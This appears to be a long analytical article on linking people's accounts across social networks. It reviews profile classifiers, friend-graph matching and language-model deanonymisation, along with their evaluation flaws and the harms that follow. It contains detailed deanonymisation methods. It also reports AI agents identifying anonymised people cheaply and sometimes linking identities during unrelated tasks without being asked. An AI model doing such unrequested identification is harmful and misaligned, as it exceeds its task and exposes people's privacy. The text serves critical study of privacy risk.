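The datasets are less up to date than the methods. Only four of the 18 are real pairs of social networks, including Foursquare with Twitter and Flickr with MySpace, and all four come from papers published in 2015 and 2016. Seven others are artificial. The researchers took a single network, added 10% false links and deleted 15% of the real ones. Twitter and Flickr differed far more than that. The collection's accuracy measures show how highly a method ranks the right account, but not how often it would wrongly match someone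 who has no account on the other network.

*Matching and mixing* (2026) has a similar limit. It examines how much random change to a network's links will defeat matching, and part of its evidence comes from comparing a Facebook friendship graph of 720 accounts with altered versions of itself. Such results help to compare algorithms, but they can't show what share of people an attacker could identify across two networks today, because that depends on how many of the same friends people have on both. In *Invisible Trails?* (2026), a study of web tracking, Shi, Peng and colleagues say that people's friends often overlap little between domestic and international platforms, but they don't give a measurement.

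### When friends show what one person hides

Someone who hides their friend list may still appear in other people's lists. If Nora hides her list but her friend Amir's is public, his list shows the friendship unless the network removes her name. On a network where people follow one another, Nora may hide which accounts she follows but can still appear in those accounts' public follower lists.

In 2011, the average Facebook user in Labitzke and colleagues' data had 141 friends, and 59% of profiles had a public friend list. If Nora had 141 friends and they were typical, roughly 83 of them would publicly show their friendship with her. Even if only one in ten had a public list, 14 friendships would remain visible. Finding four of those friends on her other account would be enough to satisfy the researchers' rule.

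Nora's profile alone would not lead anyone to these 14 lists. To reconstruct her friend list, someone would have to collect many profiles and search their lists for her account. Hiding her list is therefore useful against a curious acquaintance. It helps much less against a company that already has a large part of the graph, and her safety then depends mostly on her friends' settings.

Contacts can also reveal facts that a profile leaves out. *All liaisons are dangerous when all your friends are known to us* describes a way to infer users' characteristics from a small sample of other users whose characteristics are known. Its experiments used information that people usually consider sensitive, and it concludes that publishing one's contacts is enough to put privacy at risk.

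### Who can see friend graphs today?

The company that runs a network can see the whole graph, including lists that users have hidden. Outsiders' access varies widely. In 2009, researchers could collect large graphs through the interfaces that networks offered to programmers. Facebook and X have since restricted theirs. Since 2015, an app on Facebook can retrieve only those of a user's friends who also use the app, and X ended free access to its interface in 2023. Outsiders now have to pay, get permission or copy pages one by one, which the networks try to prevent.

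Bluesky's protocol stores every follow as a public record, so anyone with enough storage can assemble the graph of who follows whom. People can build their own apps and researchers can study the network without the company's permission, but anyone trying to identify users has the same access.

Pseudonymous users are the most exposed. Narayanan and Shmatikov pointed out that LiveJournal had public connections and many pseudonymous profiles, so an attacker could treat it as a published anonymous graph. An attacker can use Bluesky's graph the same way, but would still need a named graph from another network, enough known matches to start from, and enough connections common to both networks. Someone who follows the same friends under a pseudonym would be much easier to recognise than someone who follows entirely different accounts.

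A complete, open follow graph also lets someone search for a person's accounts without starting from a name, which removes an obstacle that protected people in Labitzke and colleagues' study. Three of the four networks they studied never returned more than 545 profiles for one search, so it was hard to find someone who used a different name on each network. The researchers expected this protection to disappear if networks offered more powerful search.

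Restricting an interface also doesn't affect copies that people already have. Researchers can still download old friendship graphs, and the Facebook data in *Matching and mixing* came from a public collection at Stanford University.

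## Why do classifiers that do well in tests fail on a whole social network?

Suppose 1,000 people each have one account on each of two networks, and nobody else uses either. Comparing every account on one network with every account on the other gives a million pairs, of which 1,000 match and 999,000 don't. A classifier that finds 90% of the matching pairs and wrongly accepts 1% of the others will produce 900 correct matches and 9,990 false ones. Its precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%.

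This classifier looks excellent by other measures. It classifies 99% of the pairs correctly. In a test with 1,000 matching pairs and only 1,000 non-matching ones, it would make 900 correct matches and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%.

### A small error rate and a great many pairs

Class imbalance is the vast excess of non-matching over matching pairs in a real network. If there are n non-matching pairs for every matching one, then

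precision = recall ÷ (recall + n × false-match rate)

The false-match rate is the share of non-matching pairs that the classifier accepts. With a recall of 90% and a false-match rate of 1%, the formula gives these values:

| Non-matching pairs per matching pair | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 999 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.009% |

The classifier is the same in every row. It is 90 times as likely to accept a matching pair as a non-matching one, so acceptance is strong evidence of a match. But in the example the odds of a match start at 1 to 999, and acceptance raises them only to about 1 to 11. To reach 95% precision with the same recall, the classifier could wrongly accept at most one non-matching pair in about 21,000. With a million non-matching pairs per match, the limit would be about one in 21 million.

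The imbalance between matching and non-matching pairs gets worse as networks grow. If both networks grow tenfold, the number of matching pairs rises tenfold and the number of non-matching pairs a hundredfold. Recall and AUC (the chance that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching one) don't depend on this imbalance, so a study can report high values for both even if nearly all the matches its classifier found on a whole network would be false.

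Searching by name reduces the imbalance by cutting the candidates from millions of profiles to a few hundred. But the profiles it removes are the ones that are easiest to reject. A classifier that accepts one random stranger in 1,000 may accept one namesake in ten, so the false-match rate is higher among the candidates that remain.

### From random strangers to namesakes

Goga and colleagues tested the same kinds of classifier on random strangers and on namesakes. The first test used 850 random matching pairs and all their combinations, and three of the four classifiers found more than 90% of the matching pairs at 95% precision. Each person had hundreds of possible wrong matches, but few of those strangers had a similar name.

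The second test simulated a search of all of Facebook. For each Twitter profile, the candidate set contained the Facebook profiles with the same or a similar name, about 320 per person. At 95% precision, the SVM now found only 15% of the matching pairs. Naive Bayes did much worse, with a precision of 4.5% at a recall of 23%.

These figures mean that, for every 1,000 people, the SVM made 150 correct matches and about 8 false ones, while Naive Bayes made 230 correct matches and about 4,900 false ones. Naive Bayes accepted only about 1.5% of the roughly 320,000 namesakes' profiles, but it still made about 21 false matches for every correct one.

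The classifiers failed because the wrong candidates now resembled the right one. The number of candidates doesn't explain the drop, since both tests had hundreds per person.

Even the second test is easier than a real search. Its candidates came from a name search, so it left out strangers with a different name but the same screen name or photo. It also included only people who had a Facebook account.

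### Why judging each attribute separately fails

Naive Bayes weighs each attribute separately, so it gives far too much weight to similar names when it is trained on random pairs. Suppose one random stranger in 1,000 has a similar name. In Goga and colleagues' data, 77% of matching pairs have similar names, so a similar name gets a likelihood ratio of 0.77 ÷ 0.001, or 770.

Now take a namesake who has nothing else in common with the person. The lack of any other agreement should count against a match, but it counts for little because many true matches lack it too. Of the matching pairs, 62% had no similar screen name, 66% no common friends, 92% no matching photo and 77% no matching location. If random strangers practically never agree on these attributes, the ratios multiply to

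770 × 0.62 × 0.66 × 0.92 × 0.77 = 223

The training data has equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so the classifier starts from odds of 1 to 1 and gives a 99.6% probability that the namesake is the right person. In a candidate set where everyone has a similar name, the name match should have had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because a similar screen name also raises a candidate's score. It gets a large ratio because a random stranger hardly ever has one. But a namesake often does, since both people may have based their screen names on the same real name, and so passes the higher threshold too.

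An SVM can learn to match profiles with similar names only when they also share friends or a photo, but its training data must include pairs of different people who share only a name.

### Training on namesakes

A hard negative is a non-matching pair that looks like a match, such as two strangers called Nora Veldin. When Goga and colleagues added 850 pairs of similarly named strangers to the training data, the SVM's recall on the realistic test rose from 15% to 19%, still at 95% precision.

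This simple change finds about a quarter more matches but still misses four out of five. Better training can't make up for information missing from the profiles. Most of the pairs that the SVM still missed had no visible common friends, and without those a true match often looks just like a namesake.

### Accepting only one answer

If people have at most one account on the second network, the program can do better by comparing the candidates with one another.

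Suppose the program gives Nora's own profile a probability of 0.97 and two other Nora Veldins 0.94 and 0.92. With a threshold of 0.9, it would label all three as hers, one correctly and two falsely. Keeping only the best candidate removes both false matches. Goga and colleagues found that this rule raised recall to 26%. The rule can't find new matches by itself, but it removes so many false ones that the researchers could lower the threshold and stay at 95% precision.

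The highest-scoring candidate may also be wrong. If the top two score 0.93 and 0.92, there is hardly any reason to prefer the first, whereas a lead of 0.93 over 0.40 is convincing. Goga and colleagues' last improvement was to accept the top candidate only if it clearly beat the runner-up, which raised recall to 29%. Narayanan and Shmatikov's eccentricity check applies the same rule to friend graphs.

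| SVM at 95% precision | Matching pairs found |
|---|---|
| Random strangers as wrong candidates | more than 90% |
| Namesakes as wrong candidates | 15% |
| Also trained on namesakes | 19% |
| Keeping only the best candidate | 26% |
| Requiring a clear lead over the runner-up | 29% |

In the last row, out of 1,000 people the program links 290 correctly and 15 wrongly, and gives no answer for the other 695.

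Both rules can miss accounts when someone has two on the second network. If Nora runs one for herself and one for her pottery, keeping the best candidate finds at most one of them. Requiring a clear lead may find neither, because her two accounts can score too closely for either to lead clearly.

### When the right profile isn't there

Everyone in these tests had a Facebook profile to find. Goga and colleagues simulated people without one by removing the right profile from each candidate set and running the program again. It still returned a match for 1% of people. About half of these matches were another account of the same person or an impersonator's copy, so the program rarely matched someone to an ordinary stranger's profile.

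However, even 1% matters if most people have no account on the second network. Suppose the version with 29% recall gives a wrong answer for 1.5% of people who have an account and 1% of people who don't:

| People with an account, out of 1,000 | Correct matches | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 | 15 | 95% |
| 500 | 145 | 13 | 92% |
| 100 | 29 | 11 | 73% |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 22% |

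The real figures would be somewhat better, because some of the matches counted as false are the person's own second accounts. But someone who uses this classifier to look for hidden accounts among people who mostly have none would still get many more false matches than the reported 5%.

Impersonators cause some false matches. The researchers estimate that about 1% of Twitter users have a lookalike profile. At 29% recall and 95% precision, the program can give wrong answers for only 1.5% of people. If lookalikes are as common on Facebook and the program accepts them, they could account for most of those errors. More training wouldn't help much, because a good copy has the same name, photo and location as the original.

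Requiring the best match to score clearly higher than the next gives some protection against impersonators. If Nora and her impersonator are both on the second network, their profiles may score about the same, and the program will choose neither. But if Nora has never joined, no other profile scores close to the impersonator's, and the program may well accept it.

### Can people do better?

Goga and colleagues also gave the task to workers on Mechanical Turk, who matched 40% of the profiles correctly and 4% wrongly. They report this as 96% precision, which is right if the 4% is a share of the declared matches. If both figures are shares of all the profiles, 40 of every 44 declared matches were correct, and the precision is 91%.

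People found 40% of the matches, while the best version of the program found 29%. If people's precision was only 91%, part of their lead comes from accepting more mistakes, because the program would also find more matches with a lower threshold.

In another version of the experiment, the right profile was always among those shown. The workers matched 58% correctly, though some of those matches could have been lucky guesses. Human readers failed often too, which suggests that the program's recall is low mostly because many people's public profiles on the two networks don't have enough in common to show that they belong together.

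If a system asks a person to confirm each match, the reviewer may remove some false matches but can't be expected to recover most of the true matches the classifier rejected.

### Tests on people who want to be found

A test can also mislead because of whose accounts it contains. When Goga and colleagues tested on people who had published links to their own accounts on Google+, they reached 50% recall at 95% precision. With people found by email address, recall never rose above 29%.

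The Google+ users showed a photo and reused their screen name more often, as people who want to be recognised would. People who keep their accounts apart would be harmed most by an unwanted link, but they don't publish links themselves, so the test leaves them out and its results are least informative about them.

Collecting more pairs the same way makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias, because the additional people have also chosen to be found.

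The bias can affect training too. A classifier that learns from people who nearly always show a photo may treat a missing photo as a sign that two accounts belong to different people. It would then reject many true matches among people who fill in their profiles less carefully.

### Do newer methods pass harder tests?

Most recent matching methods use neural networks, and many compare people's writing, movements or connections instead of their names. Their tests often have the weaknesses that Goga and colleagues identified in 2015. *From Identification to Obfuscation* (Min, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of matching methods and defences against them, describes most existing datasets as relatively small. The most widely used one pairs Twitter with Foursquare, an app for sharing the places one visits. According to the survey, the reported results are not directly comparable, because researchers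 prepare the data differently and train on different shares of the known pairs.

Min and colleagues call for standard benchmarks to solve this. Testing two methods on the same data would show which is better, but if the data had only a few thousand accounts and no strangers who are easily mistaken for the same person, the results would still overstate how well both methods work on a whole network.

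*StyleLink* (Xu and Fung, 2025) illustrates the effect of a small candidate set. Xu and Fung measured 274 features of people's writing, such as punctuation, misspellings and abbreviations. They combined these with each person's connections in a graph neural network, which describes an account partly by the accounts connected to it. A second network then learned to translate descriptions of X accounts into descriptions of Foursquare accounts. The data contained 5,120 X accounts and 5,313 Foursquare accounts, with 1,609 known pairs.

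For 57.5% of the people in the test, the ten most similar accounts included the right one. The paper calls this share "precision at 10", but it isn't precision in the usual sense, since even a successful list contains nine wrong accounts. Picking ten accounts at random would succeed about 0.2% of the time, so writing style and connections carry a lot of information about identity.

The right account would also rank lower on a larger network. Suppose it ranks fifth among 5,313 accounts, behind four strangers. On a network a thousand times larger with similar members, about 4,000 strangers would score higher. The right account would then fall far outside the top ten, even though the method describes the person just as well.

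*Adap-UIL* (2025), which compares accounts by their position in the friend graph, used similarly small networks. One test had 1,792 Facebook users and 3,493 Twitter users, with 1,515 known pairs, so about 85% of the Facebook users had a Twitter account in the data. The other test used two graphs from the Chinese network Douban, and all 1,118 people in the smaller graph were also among the 3,906 in the larger one. When nearly everyone has a match, a program that always gives an answer makes few extra mistakes by doing so.

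Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did add people without a match in *Hierarchical Attention Network with Correction for Cross-Domain User Association*. Their program, HANCUA, compares the places and times that people share on two networks. Its first choice was correct in 69% of cases with Foursquare and Twitter, and 76% with Instagram and Twitter, where each network had between 1,228 and 2,970 users. They then added 5% to 20% more users who were on only one network. With Foursquare and Twitter, accuracy at first rose slightly to 70%, and it stayed above 67%.

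They interpret this as outstanding resistance to noise, but 20% is a mild test. Quelle and colleagues found no Bluesky account for more than four out of five of the academics they looked for. HANCUA also assigns probabilities that add up to one across a fixed list of users, so it always ranks somebody first and has no separate answer for a person who isn't on the list.

In other studies, the program judges pairs of accounts, which brings back the problem of class imbalance. *Correlation-Attention Masked Temporal Transformer for User Identity Linkage Using Heterogeneous Mobility Data* (Yan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also compares the places and times that people share. Its method, MT-Link, had an AUC of 87.9% for Twitter and Facebook. If the non-matching pairs in the test resembled random strangers, then on average about 12% of strangers would score higher than the right person, or roughly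 870 of the 7,146 Facebook accounts in the data.

The paper doesn't give the ratio of non-matching to matching pairs, but we can work it out for another of its datasets, which pairs an internet provider's records with accounts on the Chinese network Weibo. An older method in the comparison scored 25% macro-precision and 50% macro-recall there. A program gets these scores if it gives the same answer for every pair and half of the pairs match. The test must therefore have had about one non-matching pair for every match.

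On this balanced test, MT-Link had a macro-recall of 79%. Macro-recall is the average of the share of matching pairs accepted and the share of non-matching pairs rejected. If the two shares were about equal, MT-Link wrongly accepted about one non-matching pair in five. Comparing one person with all 20,624 Weibo accounts in the data would then produce around 4,000 false matches. MT-Link still did much better than the older methods, and its score could be useful alongside names and photos, but it could not link accounts by itself, even on a small network.

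The people in these datasets are also unusual. Xu and Fung took their known pairs from links that people had published in their Foursquare profiles. MT-Link and HANCUA work only for people who share their locations on two networks, and most accounts would have no such data to compare.

Some recent work tests larger candidate sets. When Lermen and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 10 to 89,000, their language-model method's recall at 90% precision fell from 90% to 55%. But everyone they looked for had an account among the candidates and had published the link to it. Quelle and colleagues avoided both conditions by using a random sample, but 1,500 searches by hand produced only 267 matching pairs, which may explain why few others do the same.

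## Can accounts be linked when names, photos and friends do not match?

Suppose Nora also posts on a discussion forum, where she calls herself Kiln Hare, uses a drawing of a hare as her picture and follows nobody she knows. None of the five profile attributes connects this account to her others. Some people are in the same position without trying to hide, such as the 7% in Goga and colleagues' data who had no consistent attribute between their Facebook and Twitter profiles.

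Her posts can still identify her through where and when she writes them, the subjects she returns to, her habits of wording and the facts she occasionally reveals. Suppose that over two years Kiln Hare mentions living in Leeds, teaching pottery and having a twin. If one person in 2,000 teaches pottery, one in 50 has a twin, and the two facts are unrelated, about eight of the 800,000 people in Leeds fit the description. One more fact, true of one person in 100, would probably leave only Nora.

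### Where and when people post

Goga, Lei and colleagues (2013) ran an early test of this kind of evidence in *Exploiting Innocuous Activity for Correlating Users Across Sites*. They tried to link accounts on Twitter, Flickr and the business review site Yelp using only the places, times and words of people's posts. As in Goga's later work, they used email addresses to establish which accounts belonged to the same person.

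To compare places, the researchers divided each of five US urban areas into 10,000 zones, small in busy districts and large in parks, and calculated how a person's posts were spread across them. Each post also counted a little towards neighbouring zones, so that posts from two nearby streets would look similar. They then compared the two accounts' lists of zones by cosine similarity, the measure that face recognition uses for embeddings.

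In San Francisco, the candidate set contained about 75,000 Twitter accounts. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the wrong accounts passed, and measured how many of the right ones did:

| Evidence | Flickr to Twitter | Yelp to Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 60% | 44% |
| Times | 13% | not tested |
| Words | 10% | 6% |
| Places and times | 70% | not tested |
| Screen names | 77% | 7% |

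Yelp users often go by a first name and an initial, so their screen names hardly help. Places found about six times as many of their Twitter accounts. (The abstract says "37% more", but this is the difference in percentage points.)

However, 1% of 75,000 is 750 wrong accounts for each person. The researchers say it is unrealistic to expect such a method to work automatically, and suggest it could shorten the list for someone to check by hand. Even that list would often be long, because with the best combination of evidence, the right account was among the first ten for only 17% of the Flickr users and 1% of the Yelp users. The test also covered only people who had attached a location to their posts. At the time, about 5% of active Twitter users had ever done so.

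For those people, a few places narrowed the search considerably. When two accounts had three places in common, the correct match ranked in the top 750 with 80% probability and in the top 50 with 47%. Places can also rule out a match. If one account posts from Leeds and the other from Lisbon in the same minute, that is strong evidence that they belong to different people.

The timing method looked for a Flickr photo and a tweet posted within a second of each other, which usually meant an app had sent the same picture to both networks. Few people used such apps, but the method ranked the right account first for everyone with more than four of these pairs. It would not work on Kiln Hare, because Nora has no reason to send the same picture to an account she keeps separate.

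Similar daily posting times are much weaker evidence, since millions of people post at lunchtime and in the evening. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026) compares the posting schedules of accounts from a Russian influence operation on Twitter and Reddit. It warns that similar schedules don't establish that accounts share an operator, because ordinary institutions also keep regular hours.

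Posting times reveal more to someone who can also see which websites people visit. Shi and colleagues' method uses a tracking company's records, which an ordinary onlooker doesn't have. These records follow each visitor across many websites under a code number. The method finds the visitor who was on the first site whenever the known account posted, then looks for an account on the second site that posts when the same visitor is there.

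### Words, interests and moods

Matching accounts by their words worked poorly in the 2013 test, perhaps because people write full paragraphs on Yelp and fragments on Twitter. The researchers also got their best results after removing punctuation, capitals and the 1,000 most common words, which discards much of a person's style. *Trilateral Large-Scale OSN Account Linkability Study* (2015) found writing style quite effective for linking accounts on the same three networks, so the weak 2013 result may be due more to the method than to the words themselves.

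Vosoughi, Zhou and Roy (2016), in *Digital Stylometry*, tried to match the Twitter and Facebook accounts of 5,612 people using a year of posts. Their best method gave more weight to words that few other people used. The program ranked the right account first for 27% of people when it compared words, 10% when it compared posting times and 31% when it compared both. A random guess would succeed 0.02% of the time. Some matches may come from people who sent the same post to both networks, since the two copies would agree in wording and date. Everyone in the test had listed both accounts on Google+.

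In *Profile Matching Across Unstructured Online Social Networks*, Halimi and Ayday (2017) compared profiles on both obvious and less obvious attributes: names, locations, genders, photos, self-descriptions, posting times, post topics and how positive or negative the posts were each day. They scored each pair of profiles with a weighted sum of these comparisons. They then used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard assignment method, to match profiles one-to-one across the two networks so that the total score was as high as possible.

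Each network had 1,000 profiles in the test, and 500 people had a profile on both. The program paired these shares of the 500 correctly:

| Attributes used | Foursquare and Twitter | Google+ and Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| All | 59% | 62% |
| All except names | 17% | 29% |
| Only self-descriptions, times, topics and mood | 0.4% | 12% |

The last row is the closest to Kiln Hare's situation. The 12% came with a precision of 45%, so more than half of the declared matches were wrong. Halimi and Ayday report a recall of 46% for the same test, but they exclude people whom the program paired with the wrong profile, so the 12% is closer to recall in the usual sense.

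Mood contributed almost nothing. The researchers used only 20 posts per account and suggest that this may have been too few to measure mood.

### Letting a language model read the posts

These programs can compare coordinates, times and word counts, but not the meaning of what people write. If Kiln Hare complains that she has never had a birthday cake to herself, a human reader may guess that she has a twin, which a word count can't reveal. Large language models can often make such inferences, and Lermen and colleagues built a method that relies on this ability.

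A language model reads each account's posts and summarises what they reveal about the owner, such as work, places and interests. The program then converts each summary to an embedding and retrieves the accounts (100 in the main test) whose summaries are closest in meaning to the target's. A language model picks the most likely match from this shortlist, or none, and a stronger model checks the chosen pair. The program accepts the match only if the model's stated confidence is above a threshold.

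Comparing embeddings takes little compute, so the program can do it for a whole network. Careful reasoning takes a lot, but the strongest model has to examine only one pair per person.

In one test, the researchers replaced the confidence score with comparisons between proposed matches. A model picked the more plausible of two matches at a time, and the program used the results to rank them all. This works only for someone trying to identify many people at once, because a single match has nothing to be compared with.

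### From LinkedIn to Hacker News

In the main test, a program tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The owners had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their Hacker News accounts, but a language model removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the program looked for matches.

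For comparison, the researchers adapted a method that Narayanan and Shmatikov had used to identify people in anonymous film ratings published by Netflix. Their version describes each person by 332 possible attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and gives more weight when two profiles share a rarer one.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
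| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning helps most when mistakes have to be rare. Embedding search finds people with similar lives, but high similarity doesn't reliably show that two accounts belong to one person. A model that reads both summaries can detect that one detail is unusual or that another rules out the match. The size of the gain is a little uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives 33.0% instead of 45.1% for the same precision and number of candidates, but both figures are far above 4.4%.

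The comparison with the older method is less informative because that method was designed for tables of film ratings, and the researchers had to convert free text into a fixed list of attributes to use it. A method that compares wording directly, like the one Vosoughi and colleagues used, would have been a stronger comparison.

Recall fell slowly as the candidate set grew. At 90% precision, it went from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, while embedding search alone dropped from 48% to 27%. The researchers fitted a line to the results with reasoning:

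recall in % = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates therefore lowers the figure by about nine percentage points. The formula gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but these are extrapolations, and the second is for a candidate set more than a thousand times larger than any tested. The smaller candidate sets were random samples of Hacker News. A much larger network would have different members who write about different things, so the same rate of decline may not hold.

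In another experiment, the researchers gave an AI agent with web search the anonymised summaries of 338 Hacker News users and asked it to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly (67% recall at 90% precision), and cost $1 to $4 per person. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), which examines agents that compile dossiers on people, also lists the low cost of connecting fragments from different platforms as one of the root causes of the risk.

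### How much a person has to reveal

Two further tests split a Reddit account's history into two artificial accounts to see whether the two could be linked. In the first, one half contained a person's posts in Reddit's largest film community and the other half their posts in five smaller ones. The language model extracted which films the person discussed, when, and how much they seemed to like each one.

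| Films discussed in both halves | People | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

Overall recall was only 8.5%, because the group that was easiest to recognise made up about 2% of the people. The test also left out everyone whose two halves had no film in common. The increase is still striking, because opinions about films seem harmless and rarely mention a job or a city. Some of the increase may come from how much people write, since someone who discusses ten of the same films in two places has probably also given more detailed opinions.

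The second test split accounts by time, with a one-year gap between the halves. The task was to find 5,000 people among 10,000 candidates. The full method, including the tournament, reached 67% recall at 90% precision. Everyone in the test had written at least 200 comments over three years or more, so the result doesn't apply to people who post occasionally.

### Would it find someone who is hiding?

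A reader of Lermen and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong objected that the people in these tests weren't trying to stay anonymous. For the LinkedIn test, removing their names afterwards doesn't fully answer this objection, because the researchers left in institutions, local businesses and colleagues' names, which Kiln Hare might never have mentioned.

Split accounts avoid the bias towards people who publish links, but the two halves are alike because one person wrote both under one name and had no reason to make them differ. By contrast, someone who opens a second account to talk about an illness or a divorce may avoid every subject that appears on the first.

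Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for these reasons. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people, so a match is likely to be correct in any setting. That conclusion doesn't follow, because precision also depends on how many people the method matches correctly. At 54% recall and 90% precision, it matches about 540 people in 1,000 correctly and 60 wrongly. If people who hide reveal so little that it matches only 54 in 1,000 correctly, and it still matches 60 wrongly, precision falls to 47%. The number of wrong matches may fall too, because a model with less information should abstain more often, but the tests don't show by how much.

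The researchers also tried the agent on people who had not linked their own accounts. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and 33 of them had described their past research. The agent named 11 of those 33, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right, though this is an estimate because they had no answer key. The risk therefore isn't confined to people who publish their own links, although a description of a research project is an unusually searchable clue.

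### When few people have an account to find

Everyone in the LinkedIn test had a Hacker News account among the candidates. As with profile classifiers, precision falls when many of the people searched for have no account to find.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for it. Let π be the share of people who have a matching account. The wrong-match rate is the share of those people for whom the program picks the wrong account. The false-alarm rate is the share of people without a matching account for whom it picks any account at all. Then

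precision = π × recall ÷ (π × recall + π × wrong-match rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

As π shrinks, the last term dominates. For the Reddit accounts split by time, the researchers estimated the rates from 5,000 people who had a match and 5,000 who didn't, then used the formula to calculate results for other values of π. They report that recall at 90% precision stays at 9% or more even if only one person in 10,000 has a match.

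For a precision of 90%, meaning that nine in ten of its matches are correct, the program would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million. Among a million people, 100 would have a match, and the program would find nine of them, so it could raise only one false alarm.

A test on 5,000 people can't show that. A single false alarm would already mean a rate of one in 5,000, which is 200 times too high. Even no false alarms wouldn't be enough. If the true rate were three in 5,000, a test of this size would still have a 5% chance of showing none. The next table gives the precision for several false-alarm rates, with a recall of 9% and no wrong matches among people who have an account:

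| Share of people with a match | One in a million | One in 5,000 | Three in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nearly 100% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 10% | nearly 100% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 82% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 4% | 1.5% |

The reported recall levels off at about 9% however rare matches become. The formula produces this pattern when the measured false-alarm rate is zero, because the last term disappears. The 9% is therefore probably the recall at a threshold that none of the 5,000 people without a match happened to pass. Showing with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is below one in a million would require testing about three million people without a match and getting no false alarms. With no false alarms among 5,000, the data support 90% precision only if at least about 6% of people have a match.

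*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) gives an idea of how common false alarms can be. It tests a program that tries to recognise who wrote anonymous chatbot conversations from their other conversations. The test includes outsiders, whom the program should reject. With roughly 500 to 1,500 known users, the program correctly identified up to 10% of them in at least one conversation while wrongly accepting up to 10% of the outsiders. If there were as many outsiders as known users, that could mean about one false alarm for every person identified. The program relied on embedding search, and adding a reasoning step might have helped it reject many of the outsiders.

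### Are posts more revealing than profiles?

It is tempting to compare these results with those for profile attributes:

| Study | Evidence | Candidates per person | Ground truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goga and colleagues | Five profile attributes | About 320 with similar names | Email addresses | 29% recall at 95% precision |
| Halimi and Ayday | Names, other attributes and activity | 1,000 | Links and shared posts | 59–62% paired correctly |
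| Lermen and colleagues | Posts, with direct identifiers removed | About 89,000 | Links on profiles | 54% recall at 90% precision |

The figures can't be ranked because the tests differed in both their candidates and their data. One set had 89,000 candidates and another had only 320, but the 320 were harder to tell apart because they were chosen for their similar names. The language model had to work without names, but it could use whatever people had chosen to write over the years, while the profile classifier had only five values, some of them missing.

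Which people are tested affects recall as much as the method does. Goga and colleagues' classifier reached 50% recall on people who had published their links, which closes most of the apparent gap with the language model. Comparing the two methods fairly would require running both on the same people and the same candidates.

Profile attributes and posts probably expose different people. Someone who never posts can still be linked if they use the same name and have the same friends on every network, while someone like Kiln Hare can be linked through her posts if she writes enough.

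### What later studies add

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, went back to the Netflix ratings. In the setting with the least information about each person, AI agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. The improvement is clear but much smaller than in the LinkedIn test, where the older method found almost nobody, probably because film ratings already come in the form that method needs. The agents also sometimes linked people during other tasks, without being asked to identify anyone.

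In the newest study, *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access or list of candidates, only what they had learned in training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. It was right for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in that community over the past year, and for 2% of those by people with no recent activity there. Across the public texts in the study, it was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of at least 25%.

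The Reddit test doesn't link two accounts, because the model only has to name the account that posted the comment. Another of the study's tests comes closer, because the model has to connect an anonymous text with a real person it has learned about from other writing. The test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 55% of cases. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it the conference's public list of reviewers raised the share from 55% to 76%.

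This partly answers the objection that researchers test only people who don't mind being found. The reviewers expected to remain anonymous, though probably few disguised their style. They were also academics who publish under their own names on the subjects they review, so they had left far more to recognise them by than most people do.

Memory may also have helped in the Hacker News and Reddit tests, since posts from both sites were probably in the models' training data. Lermen and colleagues argue that memory can't be the whole explanation, because their results improved when the models reasoned for longer. But Desai and colleagues found that longer reasoning also helps a model recall people it knows only slightly. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 38% at the highest. For accounts it rated as unfamiliar,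 it got about 8% of the comments right at the highest setting and none at lower settings.

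## Who is harmed, by correct links and by wrong ones?

Suppose Kiln Hare has written on her forum about a miscarriage and about a quarrel with the college where she teaches. Nobody there knows her, so she can write freely. Once somebody links the account to Nora Veldin's professional profile, her employer can learn about both, even though the posts were already public.

Part of the harm comes from combining facts. Lermen and colleagues cite the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. Many people would tell a stranger any one of the three. The rest comes from a change of audience, because people choose what to post based on who they expect to read it.

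Sometimes an app's design makes the link. 404 Media's *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users* describes a public page in Meta's AI app that displayed people's conversations with the chatbot. Some contained embarrassing or sensitive details, and the users seemed not to realise that others could read them. The reporter could tie almost all of the chats to real people without a classifier, because users logged in with their Instagram or Facebook accounts.

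### Harassment, blackmail and violence

In 2016, users of a Russian imageboard searched for the profiles of women who had appeared in pornography with FindFace, a face-search service that covered the social network VKontakte. They then contacted the women's friends and relatives. This is one of the clearest documented cases of harassment that followed directly from a match made by software.

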